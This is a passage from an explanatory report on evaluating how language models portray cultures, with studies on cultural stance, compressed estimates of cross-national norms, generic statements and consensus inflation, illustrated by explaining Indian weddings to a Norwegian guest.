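| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 39.5% | 94.0% | 54.7% | 38.9 |

The gap is the mean for the nine other countries minus the figure for the United States. GPT-4o's percentages for the nine countries range from 42.2 for China to 72.5 for Papua New Guinea, with a mean of 58.2. Subtracting the United States figure of 6.5 gives a gap of 51.7 percentage points.

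The nine countries differed widely. India had the lowest figure of them for every model except GPT-4o, and Mistral and Qwen wrote about four in five of their Indian interviews from an insider's point of view. So the Norwegian was asking about a country where this bias was comparatively mild. Wan and colleagues describe the results as a contrast with non-Western cultures, but they compared the United States with nine countries, of which only Russia is European. Their figures can't show how the models would have treated an interview in France or Norway.

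Some of the gap may reflect a reasonable guess based on the prompts, which were in English and used phrases such as "news correspondent" and "on-the-ground interviews" that suit a reporter who has travelled. A human writer with the same instructions might also imagine a visitor in Papua New Guinea and a local in Ohio. That writer would be treating American life as the default, which is what Wan and colleagues set out to measure, but partly because of the language of the request. Repeating the prompts in Hindi, or stating where the reporter grew up, would separate the effect of the prompts from that of an American default.

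The labels are also uncertain. Two students labelled 100 of GPT-4o's scripts, and their agreement was 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A similar measure for the students and the judge together was 0.53. Random mistakes by the judge would tend to shrink the gap, so they can't explain it. But the judge would widen the gap if it labelled every unidentified reporter as American, and ten labelled scripts per country are too few to rule that out.

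The vocabulary of the scripts shows the same pattern as the stance. "Inclusion" and "individualism" were among the most distinctive words for the United States, "filial" and "lantern" for China, and "feathers" and "headdresses" for Papua New Guinea. The published formula for this list is cruder than the one above because it compares a word's raw count for one country with its count for the other nine combined. "Vibrant" could appear three times as often in the scripts about Papua New Guinea as in those about any other country and still score below zero. The list therefore favours names and local objects, and is a poor guide to the adjectives that account for much of the exoticizing.

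All five models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have rerun the benchmark on current ones. The benchmark's percentages are best treated as a reason to test a current model, and its method can be reused to do so.

### Stance in answers to ordinary questions

*Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary answers rather than interviews, in which a model has to play a person. Its corpus, SQUARE, has about 376,000 questions from 57 Reddit forums about seven countries, and more than half of the questions come from forums about India. Three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, answered every question without being told to play a local.

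A set of model judges called FRANZ then labelled the answers for several features, including stance and generalizing language. An answer counted as generalizing if it named a group and attributed a lasting trait to the whole group, as "Indians are a warm people" does. All three models usually took an outsider's stance, and generalizing language appeared in at most 15 percent of any model's answers. Ministral took an insider's stance more often than the other two models, and it also generalized more often.

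Pawar and colleagues compared how often a model generalized when it took an insider's stance and when it didn't, for each country's most common topics. The difference was mostly negligible. So Ministral's habits of taking an insider's stance and generalizing were separate, and a developer who removed one would probably still have to deal with the other. "We Indians put family above everything else" is written from an insider's stance, but it essentializes as much as the poor draft does.

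Answers that sounded as if they came from a member of the culture were more likely to express emotion, show empathy or reassure the person asking. Part of this link may come from the measurement, because the same Llama model judged both insider stance and warmth, and a phrase like "I understand how hard that is" can count as evidence of both. Pawar and colleagues warn that people who evaluate answers could similarly mistake a friendly tone for cultural knowledge.

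Two people checked 150 labels for each feature. They accepted 96 and 99 percent of the judge's "outsider" labels, but one accepted 75 percent of the "insider" labels and the other accepted all of them. Both accepted 71 percent of the "generalizing" labels and nearly all of the "non-generalizing" ones. If those rates hold for the whole corpus, when the judge labels 15 percent of answers as generalizing, about 11 or 12 percent actually are. The judge finds most of the generalizing answers but also flags many harmless ones, so a grader who uses it should reread whatever it flags.

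These results don't contradict those from the interviews. A chatbot that answers as an assistant doesn't have to speak as a member of any culture, and an answer that doesn't show whether the speaker is inside or outside the culture is likely to count as an outsider's. The countries in SQUARE are also hard to compare, because their forums discuss different things. The most common topic is food for Korea and social relations for India. Many of the people asking are probably members of the culture who want advice about their own lives. A young woman in Pune who asks how to tell her parents about her boyfriend may find an observer's account of Indian families useless, even if it would suit the Norwegian.

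### The viewpoint behind a neutral description

A text with no visible speaker can still have a point of view. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, using photographs of 3,000 street scenes from around the world. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are newer than the models in the interview experiment, described each scene eight times, once with a neutral prompt and once from the viewpoint of each of seven regions.

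The team converted the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured how far each regional version was from the neutral one. The version for Europe and North America was the closest for all three models, at an average distance of 0.134, compared with 0.174 for the other six. The neutral prompt had therefore apparently already produced something near a European or North American viewpoint.

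The difference is consistent but moderate, and it doesn't simply separate rich countries from poor ones. Oceania, which includes Australia and New Zealand, was one of the two regions furthest from the neutral version. The prompts and descriptions were all in English, which may have favoured the regions that produce much of the web's English. The distance also depends on how the models portray each region. A model with a caricatured view of Latin America would depart far from its neutral description when told to adopt a Latin American viewpoint, even if real Latin Americans would describe the street much as the neutral version does.

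Descriptions by real people are a more useful comparison for judging the word "dazzling". Zhao and colleagues took 1,000 photographs of Britain and Ireland from a public photo archive and compared the models' neutral descriptions with the contributors' own texts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the people's texts had an average positivity of 0.39, while the models' averages ranged from 0.82 to 0.98. The models' descriptions were also much more alike. Telling the models to take a British viewpoint brought their descriptions only slightly closer to the people's texts. Because models also describe British streets in glowing terms, a glowing description of an Indian wedding is weak evidence of exoticizing until the grader has seen how the same model describes a Norwegian one.

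### A stance that suits the reader

For explanations, raising every culture to the insider rate of the American interviews would be the wrong aim. A model that writes "at our weddings we walk around the fire" claims a membership it lacks. It has never taken part in a wedding, and no family will correct its account. The claim also makes the answer seem more authoritative to the Norwegian, who is in no position to question it. The steps Wan and colleagues tried for narrowing the gap made most interviews, including the American ones, sound like an outsider's.

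An answer can describe the wedding from outside without treating it as a spectacle. The better reply's sentence about the fire as a witness describes the scene as an observer would, without reacting to it. A single label for stance combines three things that a grader can check separately: whether the answer says "we" or "our" about the culture, whether it explains terms the reader may not know, and whether it reacts to what it describes.

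The most informative test is to reverse the question. The grader asks what weddings in India are like for a guest from Norway, and what weddings in Norway are like for a guest from India. Both readers are outsiders, so both answers should explain local terms. An Indian guest may need to know that a *bunad* is a regional folk costume that many Norwegians wear to weddings, and that the dinner may include a long series of speeches. If the model explains the *bunad* plainly but calls the *sari* "resplendent", it is treating India as the special case. If it describes both effusively, the cause is more likely a general habit of flattery.

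The word "traditional" is worth counting separately in the two sets of answers. A church wedding in Bergen and a Hindu wedding in Delhi both follow old forms, and both may end with a disc jockey. An answer that calls only the Indian one traditional implies that the Norwegian one is simply a wedding. Deleting the word everywhere would lose information, since families keep customs deliberately and may be proud of them. The answer can instead say what is traditional about the wedding, for example that the bride's grandmother wore the same kind of pendant, or that the priest recites the verses in Sanskrit.

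## Checking whether stated differences between cultures are real

An answer with sensible topics and plain wording can still overstate some differences between two cultures and understate others. A model might tell the Norwegian that Indian grooms arrive on horseback, as if nearly all of them did, and then assume that guests in Delhi and Bergen have the same ideas about coming late or talking during the ceremony. That answer would overstate a difference that is visible in photographs and understate one that isn't. A grader who scored only the answer as a whole could miss both mistakes, because they might cancel out.

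### The size of the differences and the order of the societies

Suppose a survey asks people in four societies how acceptable it is to chat during a wedding ceremony, on a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Three models then estimate each society's average. All the numbers are invented:

| | Survey | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society 1 | −1.5 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
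| Society 2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.25 |
| Society 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| Society 4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ratio of standard deviations | | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with the survey | | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The standard deviation measures how far the four averages typically lie from their mean. Dividing the model's standard deviation by the survey's shows whether the differences are the right size. A ratio of 1 means they are, a lower ratio means the model compresses them, and a higher one means it exaggerates them. The correlation shows whether the model rates the right societies high and low. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation and negative if the model tends to reverse the order.

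Model A understates the differences between the societies but ranks them perfectly, so a guest who relied on it would get sound but understated advice. Model B's differences are the right size, but it assigns them to the wrong societies, and Model C has both faults.

Correcting only the size would make Model C worse. Its squared errors add up to 5.25. A model that gave all four societies a 0, which is the survey's overall mean, would do slightly better with 5, and doubling Model C's estimates would raise the total to 8. If k is the ratio and r the correlation, and the model has the overall mean right, then:

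squared error / squared error from assuming no differences = 1 + k² − 2kr

For Model C this is 1.05. Dividing r by k gives the real difference to expect, on average, for each point of difference in the model's estimates, which is 0.4 for Model C. A model can therefore understate differences overall while the particular differences it states are too large.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) applied both measures to real models in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. Their human baseline was the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies in 2023 and 2024. The survey combined 15 everyday behaviours with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party or bargaining in a restaurant. People rated each scenario on the scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

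Four models each estimated the average rating for every scenario in every society five times. The team explored GPT-5's answers first. Before testing the other three models, it registered the prediction that they would also understate the differences between societies, and all three did. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are averages over the scenarios. The last column is approximate because it divides one average by the other.

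| Model | Ratio of standard deviations | Correlation across societies | Real difference per point stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

The estimated differences were less than half the size of the measured ones. Correcting for chance variation in the samples changed this little, giving ratios of 0.47 to 0.54 and correlations of 0.26 to 0.40. The models often understated the differences, but each overstated them in 7 to 17 percent of the scenarios.

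Putting the averages into the formula above makes the models look worse than the ratios alone do. Gemini's squared errors are about 9 percent smaller than if it had assumed no differences between societies. The reduction is about 2 percent for the two GPT models, and there is none for Claude. Simply scaling up the estimated differences to match the size of the real ones would make all four models less accurate.

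Within a society, the models spread their ratings of the 150 scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people did, so their ratings weren't too narrow in general. Those ratings also correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87. Much of that accuracy could come from judgments that people share almost everywhere, for example that laughing suits a party better than a funeral. A benchmark that tests one country at a time can therefore give a high score to a model that predicts differences between countries poorly.

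### Where the models did better

Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's average correlation was 0.62 for kissing on the mouth and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other models' correlations followed a similar order across behaviours.

The survey also asked why someone would disapprove of each behaviour. The models were most accurate for behaviours that people called vulgar, rather than inconsiderate or senseless. Across the 15 behaviours, the correlation between vulgarity and the models' accuracy was 0.88. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people discuss differences over vulgar conduct more openly in writing, which would be a form of reporting bias. Fifteen behaviours are too few to be confident about this.

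If the pattern holds for weddings, a model is more likely to be right about whether a couple may kiss in front of their relatives than about whether guests may talk while the priest recites. The better reply told the Norwegian that nobody would mind if guests were still eating. The models estimated this kind of ordinary norm poorly, so a grader should check it with people who go to such weddings.

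The estimates were also more accurate for richer, more developed societies, but most of that advantage disappeared once the analysis accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios. On a different measure, the models did somewhat better for Asia than for the West. When an Asian society's rating was one point above or below the average of all societies, the models' estimates moved an average of 0.26 to 0.44 points in the same direction, compared with 0.18 to 0.29 points for Western societies.

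Claims that a culture has changed also need checking. The team asked the models to estimate ratings from twenty years earlier and compared the implied changes with those between two real surveys. Three of the models got the direction right for 46 to 52 percent of scenarios, and Gemini did so for 65 percent. Guessing that every norm had loosened would have been right for 56 percent. Most of the models would therefore be poor sources for claims such as "younger Indians are more relaxed about this now".

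### Asking in the local language

The team repeated the questions for 16 societies and 30 of the scenarios in the language of each local survey. The average correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12. The differences between societies, which had been too small, also grew, making up 22 to 69 percent of the shortfall.

Larger stated differences were not always more accurate. Claude's ratio doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, but its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29, so each point of difference it stated corresponded to less real difference than before. Another test asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. When the questions were in a society's own language, the extra variation followed the survey more closely for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but not for GPT-5 or Claude. Both improvements were small enough to be due to chance.

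Algeria and Saudi Arabia are unusually easy to compare because people in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the measured differences between them, in English or in Arabic. For each point of measured difference, the models' estimates for the two countries differed by between −0.19 and 0.10 points. Using a language that several societies share gives a model little information about which one the question concerns. Asking in Hindi about weddings might similarly improve an answer about northern India without helping the model distinguish Delhi from Patna.

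### When nobody names a society

The models also rated the scenarios with no society named. Three models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, while Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. These ratings were not especially close to what Americans had said, since the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 surveyed societies, depending on the model. By default, then, the models gave ratings close to their own estimates of American norms, which differ from the norms Americans reported.

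*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) used questionnaires about moral and social values to compare models made in China and the United States with people from both countries. All the models answered more like the Americans. The two results are compatible, since a model can be closer to Americans than to Chinese people and still be closest to another of the 90 societies. For a wedding guest, this default would matter most where an answer leaves out a topic or gives advice as if it applied everywhere, such as "arrive fifteen minutes early".

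### How far the norms study can be trusted

The survey did not use representative samples. On average, 70 percent of a society's respondents were students, and the average age was 28. Society averages based on students alone were almost identical to the full averages, but this doesn't show that older people in villages would have answered the same way. The samples' answers about belief in God, freedom of choice and gender equality matched representative surveys fairly well, with correlations from 0.73 to 0.85. Telling GPT-5 to estimate students' ratings raised its average correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30, so a mismatch between students and the general population doesn't explain much of its error.

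Another possible weakness is that people in one country may choose extreme ratings more readily than people in another. The survey would then record a difference even where their norms are the same, which would make the models' ratings look more compressed than they are.

The more important limit for an explanation is that the models gave only numbers. Eriksson and colleagues asked the question in two other ways, once directly and once on a scale from 0 to 100, and found compression each time, but both versions required a number. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the models lack the information or fail to turn it into a good estimate. A model that rates two societies almost equally might still describe a real difference in a paragraph, or invent one that makes the paragraph more interesting.

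### Values and attitudes

Compression also appears in research on broad values. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) had models answer as people from different countries and placed the results on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which locates countries by their answers to values surveys. The results shifted towards the named country's real position but consistently fell short of it.

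*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tested two small open models on 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. The models impersonated individual respondents rather than explaining a culture, but Wang also compared their average answers for each country with the real averages. When the models had only a respondent's gender, age and birth year, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and further personal details brought no consistent gain.

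Wang's experiments suggest two precautions for a grader. The first is to name the ends of a scale in words. This fixed the rankings on some questions where the models had ordered countries backwards, because a high number stood for less of something and the prompt didn't say so. The second is to compare a model's answers with the average of the country's neighbours. That average gave more accurate levels than the models did and ranked the countries about as well. An answer about India that is no better than an average of Pakistan, Nepal and Bangladesh doesn't show knowledge of India in particular.

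*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) compared OpenAI models' estimates of moral values in 48 countries with a survey of more than 90,000 people. The models estimated how the average person in each country would rate statements about six values: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. They overestimated overall moral concern in some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in some non-Western countries, such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Overall, they tended to overestimate concern for care and underestimate concern for purity.

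In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), Zewail says the models portray people in less Western countries as "less morally concerned than they actually are". *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) reports in its abstract that the Middle East is especially badly represented. A model that underestimates people's concern for purity, which includes ideas of sanctity and of avoiding degradation, might attribute a meatless wedding dinner to taste when the family is avoiding meat for religious reasons.

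Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass, and the results reveal a key blind spot*, an article for the news site PsyPost, that the team also checked whether using English had caused the underestimates. It surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries and questioned the models in the local languages, and the underestimates remained. A different moral questionnaire, with data from 63 countries, gave a similar pattern. The GPT models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now old. The main survey took place online, so its respondents may be more educated and more connected than their compatriots.

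A model whose estimates are too high for the West and too low elsewhere can either compress or exaggerate the differences between countries. Suppose Nigerians average 4.2 and Canadians 3.4 on the survey's 1-to-5 scale (these numbers are invented). A model that is 0.3 too low for Nigeria and 0.3 too high for Canada gives 3.9 and 3.7, which shrinks a real gap of 0.8 points to 0.2. If both countries really average 3.8, the same errors give 3.5 and 4.1, a gap of 0.6 points where none exists. A grader therefore needs the countries' real averages as well as the model's errors, and should calculate the ratio separately for each value.

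An earlier paper, *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023), reports a result more favourable to the models, but considers whether they were repeating stereotypes that happened to be accurate. Relying on stereotypes would be unreliable because people's beliefs about national character are often wrong. The paper cites a 2016 review in which only three of seven comparisons based on representative samples found a correlation above 0.30 between a national stereotype and people's measured personalities. Of the comparisons based on less careful samples, 17 percent did.

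### The same story with different names

Numerical estimates don't show how a model portrays a culture in its writing. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models adapt a whole story to a culture or only swap in names and objects. Five models wrote children's stories on 125 topics, such as honesty, for children of 193 nationalities. In the paper's illustration of swapping, Mark buys a sandwich after baseball practice in Chicago and returns the extra change, while Biren does the same with a samosa after cricket practice in Bangalore. In a more thoroughly adapted version, Biren drives an auto-rickshaw in Mumbai and turns back through the traffic to return a passenger's bag.

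The team trained a program to identify the nationality from the story. With stories by GPT-4o mini, it scored 0.968, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score 0.005. The team then hid the words most strongly associated with each nationality, a few more at a time, until the program did no better than guessing. This required hiding 11 percent of the vocabulary for GPT-4o mini, and between 9 and 17 percent across the five models. These are percentages of the different words in the whole collection, not the share of words in a story that were local.

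With the markers removed, the stories were more alike across nationalities than the originals had been. A phrase introducing a young boy by name appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities. But for GPT-4o mini, two stories on the same topic for different nationalities still shared only about 2 percent of their four-word sequences, up from 1.6 percent. This was 83 percent of the overlap between two stories for the same nationality, so changing the nationality made little further difference to the wording.

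Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the models mostly reuse a common template. The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages make it look, because the measure compares wording, not plots. Two stories can describe the same returned change without sharing a phrase. Hiding words can also remove a difference in plot. If only the Indian stories feature a quarrel between cousins in a large household, "cousins" may count as a marker and be hidden. The program had learned from complete stories, so it may have relied on the easy clues and never learned the subtler ones that remained. Stories for the same nationality did stay slightly more alike than the others, so some differences between nationalities remained after the words were hidden.

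The study also used fairly old models, and children's stories about honesty probably tend to follow a stock plot in any country. It didn't compare the models with human authors. If stories about honesty by Indian and Norwegian writers also became hard to tell apart after a tenth of the stories' vocabulary was removed, the result would be weaker evidence about models.

### Surface difference over assumed sameness

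Together, these studies suggest that models add local names and objects to a way of life that they portray as much the same everywhere. Such an answer would tell the Norwegian about a horse, a *sari* and a fire but otherwise describe American or vaguely international manners. The stories fit this pattern best. The norms study supports the claim about sameness, as does the tendency of models to default to their picture of American norms.

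The rest of the evidence fits less well. A model biased toward sameness would generate few statements of difference, but the four models in the norms study generated many and often attributed the differences to the wrong societies. Rules about kissing and flirting are also hard to dismiss as surface details, because they express ideas of modesty that many people take seriously. The moral values study found errors in both directions, and its overall pattern could reflect exaggeration as easily as compression.

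*Metaphors We Compute By* provides a counterexample. When Gemini 3 Flash was asked for metaphors for death associated with India, in 17 of 20 attempts it compared death to a clay pot breaking and the air inside rejoining the sky. The image comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy, and is more than an American idea with an Indian object added. However, the answers were too narrow, as the model offered almost nothing else, although the prompt asked for something rooted in the culture.

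Reporting bias may be a better explanation, because it doesn't depend on whether a difference is visible. It could explain why the models were accurate about kissing and why Wang's models ranked political and social attitudes fairly well. The two explanations make different predictions about visible things that people rarely mention, such as plastic chairs, and invisible things that they often discuss, such as attitudes to divorce. If models estimate national differences in attitudes to divorce accurately but get differences in plastic chairs wrong, that would favor reporting bias over visibility.

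The claim that models overstate visible differences has had the least direct testing. A grader could ask a model how many of 100 Hindu weddings in Delhi have a groom on horseback, and how many of 100 weddings in Bergen have a bride in a *bunad*, then compare the estimates with counts from local photographers or wedding halls. The grader could also ask how acceptable guests in each city find it to arrive an hour late, and compare the model's estimates with a local survey. Accurate or low estimates for the horse and the *bunad* would be evidence against the claim that models exaggerate visible differences. If the model also correctly estimated which city is more tolerant of lateness and by how much, that would count against the claim that models assume both cultures share the same norms. The grader should also have the model write ordinary paragraphs about both cities, because it may estimate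 a difference correctly but leave it out when answering a guest.

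## Checking whether variety within a culture is kept

A model can correctly estimate Delhi's average tolerance of lateness and still fail to show how much people there differ. If it says "Indians are relaxed about time", a Norwegian guest may arrive an hour late when the host family starts promptly. Graders can judge such a sentence better if they first know how much members of a culture usually differ.

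### How much people in one country differ

*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies of four values that the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede made standard in management research: power distance (accepting inequality of power as normal), individualism, masculinity (putting competition and success before care and quality of life) and uncertainty avoidance (unease with unclear situations). Across 32 countries and regions, 79 to 84 percent of the variance, a measure of spread, was within countries, depending on the value, and the rest was between them.

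These percentages are based on averages of whole samples, such as groups of students or managers, rather than on individuals. Averaging removes most of the differences between the people in a sample, which probably makes the share of variation between countries too high. Other features of the data lower that share. The variation within countries includes differences between surveys from different decades. The team also treated the Arab countries as one region and most of Africa as another, so a difference between Egypt and Morocco counts as variation within a single place.

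Country explains a smaller share of the variation in individuals' survey answers. Hofstede himself reported that it accounted for 4.2 percent of the variance in his respondents' answers, and a later reanalysis of his data put the share at 1 to 7 percent. Noise in single survey questions lowers these figures. The true share is uncertain, but in all of these estimates most of the variation is within countries.

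Occupation sometimes mattered more than country. Seven occupational groups accounted for about half of the variance in power distance, but for 12.8 percent of the variance in masculinity, where country accounted for 18.5 percent. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. They don't extend this to language, food or customs, where country may be the best grouping.

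A wedding involves both customs and values. Whether the couple circle a fire depends on religion and region, but who decides the guest list is partly a question of authority and may depend on the family's class. The better reply to the Norwegian mentions region, religion and a disagreement between generations, but not class.

### Real averages and wrong guesses

A large share of variation within countries doesn't make the countries' averages equal. If s is the share between countries, then:

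standard deviation of the country averages = √(s / (1 − s)) × standard deviation within a country

With s at 20 percent, the standard deviation of country averages is half that of individual scores within a country. A country one standard deviation above the mean of the averages therefore differs from a country one below it by one standard deviation of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the higher country outscores one from the lower country 76 percent of the time. With Hofstede's 4.2 percent, the figure is 62 percent.

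Differences of this size are real, but anyone who used them to guess which of two people scores higher would be wrong between a quarter and two-fifths of the time. Taras and colleagues write that significant differences between national averages "do not mean that people in the countries are actually different". This is a fair warning about individuals but too strong a claim about groups. An average difference can help a caterer decide when to serve 500 guests, though it is little help to a guest wondering whether one particular aunt will mind.

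### What readers take from a general statement

"Indian grooms arrive on horseback" is a generic statement, so readers have to infer how many grooms do this. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman studied such inferences in 2010. Some participants read sentences about invented animals, such as "Lorches have purple feathers", and estimated what percentage of lorches have them. Their estimates averaged about 95 percent. Others were told that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of lorches had purple feathers, and judged whether the same sentence was true. The percentages at which they called it true averaged about 70.

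The 70 is an average of all the levels at which people accepted the sentence, not the lowest level they accepted. Someone who accepted it at 50, 70 and 90 percent would average 70, and someone who accepted it at every level would average 50. Many participants therefore accepted the sentence when it was true of half the animals or fewer. When the sentences began with "most", the gap between the two averages disappeared.

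Cella and colleagues tested whether the same happens with groups of people. In one of their four studies, 213 American adults read about invented animals or invented peoples on a large island, with traits such as sleeping under trees. The gap was about as large for peoples as for animals. In a supplementary study, other participants, who read no generic statements, expected the members of a people to vary more than the members of an animal species. Those who read generic statements generalized as widely about people as about animals. Generic statements thus seem to override the usual expectation that people differ.

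A writer who knows that half the grooms in a city ride a horse to their weddings can honestly write that grooms there arrive on horseback, but readers will take this to mean nearly all grooms. A fact-checker might approve the sentence. Although Pawar and colleagues found generalizing language in only a minority of models' answers, one such sentence may be enough to mislead a reader.

The participants knew nothing about these groups, which limits how far the results apply. People accept "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" although fewer than 1 percent of mosquitoes do, and a reader who knows how few do won't conclude from the sentence that nearly all mosquitoes carry it. The Norwegian has heard of India but may know as little about its weddings as the participants knew about lorches.

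Generic statements are also hard to disprove. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* points out that one boy who doesn't play with trucks disproves "All boys play with trucks" but not "Boys play with trucks". This weakens Osland and Bird's idea that a learner can use a stereotype as a first guess and then correct it, because a groom who arrives by car won't seem to contradict what the Norwegian has read.

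Generic statements can change how people think of a group itself, as well as how common they think a trait is within it. Cella and colleagues cite several experiments in which generic language encouraged essentialist thinking. In one, by Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek (2012), four-year-olds and adults heard about an invented group of people who varied in race, age and sex. Hearing generic statements about it led both children and adults to see the group as a fundamentally distinct kind of people.

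People may need less evidence to generalize about some traits than others. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* discusses the theory that people accept a generic statement more readily when it concerns something harmful or beneficial, such as sharks biting swimmers. Cimpian and colleagues found that participants more readily accepted generic statements about invented animals when the traits were dangerous. The evidence is mixed for groups of people, since an earlier study reviewed by Cella and colleagues found that statements about threatening and helpful traits were equally acceptable. If the theory holds for people, warnings about a country's food or taxi drivers would spread on especially weak evidence.

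### Measuring how far members agree

An answer can also go wrong by inventing variety. If nearly everyone in a community agrees about something, the answer should say so. Cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists have used since the 1980s, estimates how far a group agrees and what it agrees on. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, apply it in these steps:

1. Members of the group answer the same questions on a numerical scale.
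2. The researcher correlates each member's answers with every other member's. The resulting table is the agreement matrix.
3. The researcher calculates the matrix's first eigenvector, a list with one weight per member. It describes the single pattern that accounts for as much of the agreement as possible. Its eigenvalue measures how much that is.
4. Each weight, without its plus or minus sign, is divided by a value near the top of the list (the 99th percentile). This gives the member's "competence", or closeness to the shared pattern.
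5. The first eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the variance explained, which measures how strongly the group agrees.
6. The average of the members' answers, weighted by competence, gives the group's consensus answer to each question.

"Competence" is an unfortunate name for the score, because a bride who rejects the usual ceremony will score low even if she knows the custom better than her relatives do. Pothugunta and Lalor also warn against treating a high score as a sign of better cultural knowledge.

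Suppose there are three members and every pair has the same correlation, r. The matrix has 1 on its diagonal and r everywhere else, and its eigenvalues are 1 + 2r, 1 − r and 1 − r, which add up to 3. If r isn't negative, then:

variance explained = (1 + 2r) / 3

| r | Eigenvalues | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 1.4, 0.8, 0.8 | 47% |
| 0.8 | 2.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 87% |

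The first eigenvalue explains 33 percent of the variance even among three people who have nothing in common, so a figure from a small group means little on its own. In larger groups, the variance explained approaches r, the correlation between each pair of members. With 60 members, it would be 21 percent for r = 0.2 and 80 percent for r = 0.8. A low ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second means that no single pattern dominates. For three people, this ratio is 1.75 for r = 0.2 and 13 for r = 0.8.

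A high figure doesn't guarantee that the group agrees. If two people rate five wedding customs 5, 1, 5, 1, 5 and two others rate them 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, one pattern explains 100 percent of the variance, because the two sets of ratings are mirror images. The weights of the two sides have opposite signs, which would reveal the split, but the fourth step drops the signs. All four people then get the same competence, and the "consensus" is 3 on every custom, a rating that nobody gave. A grader should check the signs before trusting the result, and treat two opposed camps as a dispute to explain.

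### Ten models in place of a country

Pothugunta and Lalor used the method to compare models with respondents to the World Values Survey in ten countries, on 146 questions in 12 domains. Ten models answered six wordings of each question, and most wordings asked how someone from the country would answer. This gave 60 rows of answers per country. Five of the countries are ethnically diverse (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States) and five are less diverse (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands).

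In the table, "match" is the share of questions on which the models' consensus answer, after rounding, equaled the people's. "Extra agreement" is the models' variance explained minus the people's, in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is for the diverse countries and the second is for the others.

| Domain | Match | Extra agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 80%, 88% | +22.8, +12.1 |
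| Religious values | 100%, 80% | +16.7, +17.6 |
| Science and technology | 36%, 48% | +20.2, +15.0 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44%, 36% | −3.1, −30.5 |

On corruption and religion, the models mostly gave the same consensus answers as people but agreed with one another more than people did. Pothugunta and Lalor call this consensus inflation. On science and technology, the models agreed with one another on answers that often differed from people's. Across both groups of countries and all 12 domains, agreement was higher among the models than among people in 18 of 24 comparisons.

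The happiness domain is the clearest exception, but its name is misleading. Its sample questions cover how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, shelter or a cash income, or felt unsafe at home. Most people in Japan or the Netherlands can probably answer "never" to nearly all of them, so their agreement would reflect similar living conditions more than a shared belief. The gap was much smaller in the diverse countries, perhaps because several of them are poorer and hardship there is less evenly spread.

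The 60 rows are a poor stand-in for a population because they differ only in the model or the wording, while real respondents differ because they have led different lives. The team also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero, so a model always gives its most likely answer. If it estimates that 55 percent of Peruvians would say most officials are corrupt and 45 percent would say only a few are, it answers "most" every time, and the view of the other 45 percent never appears. Asking how "someone from Peru" would answer also invites a typical reply. Five of the ten models are versions of Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and may give similar answers.

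Other features of the design could make the models agree less. The smallest models often fitted the human pattern worst, and their errors would add disagreement unrelated to culture. The number of questions affects both sides of the comparison. With only five, as in the happiness and corruption lists, the first pattern explains at least a quarter of the variance even if everyone answers at random.

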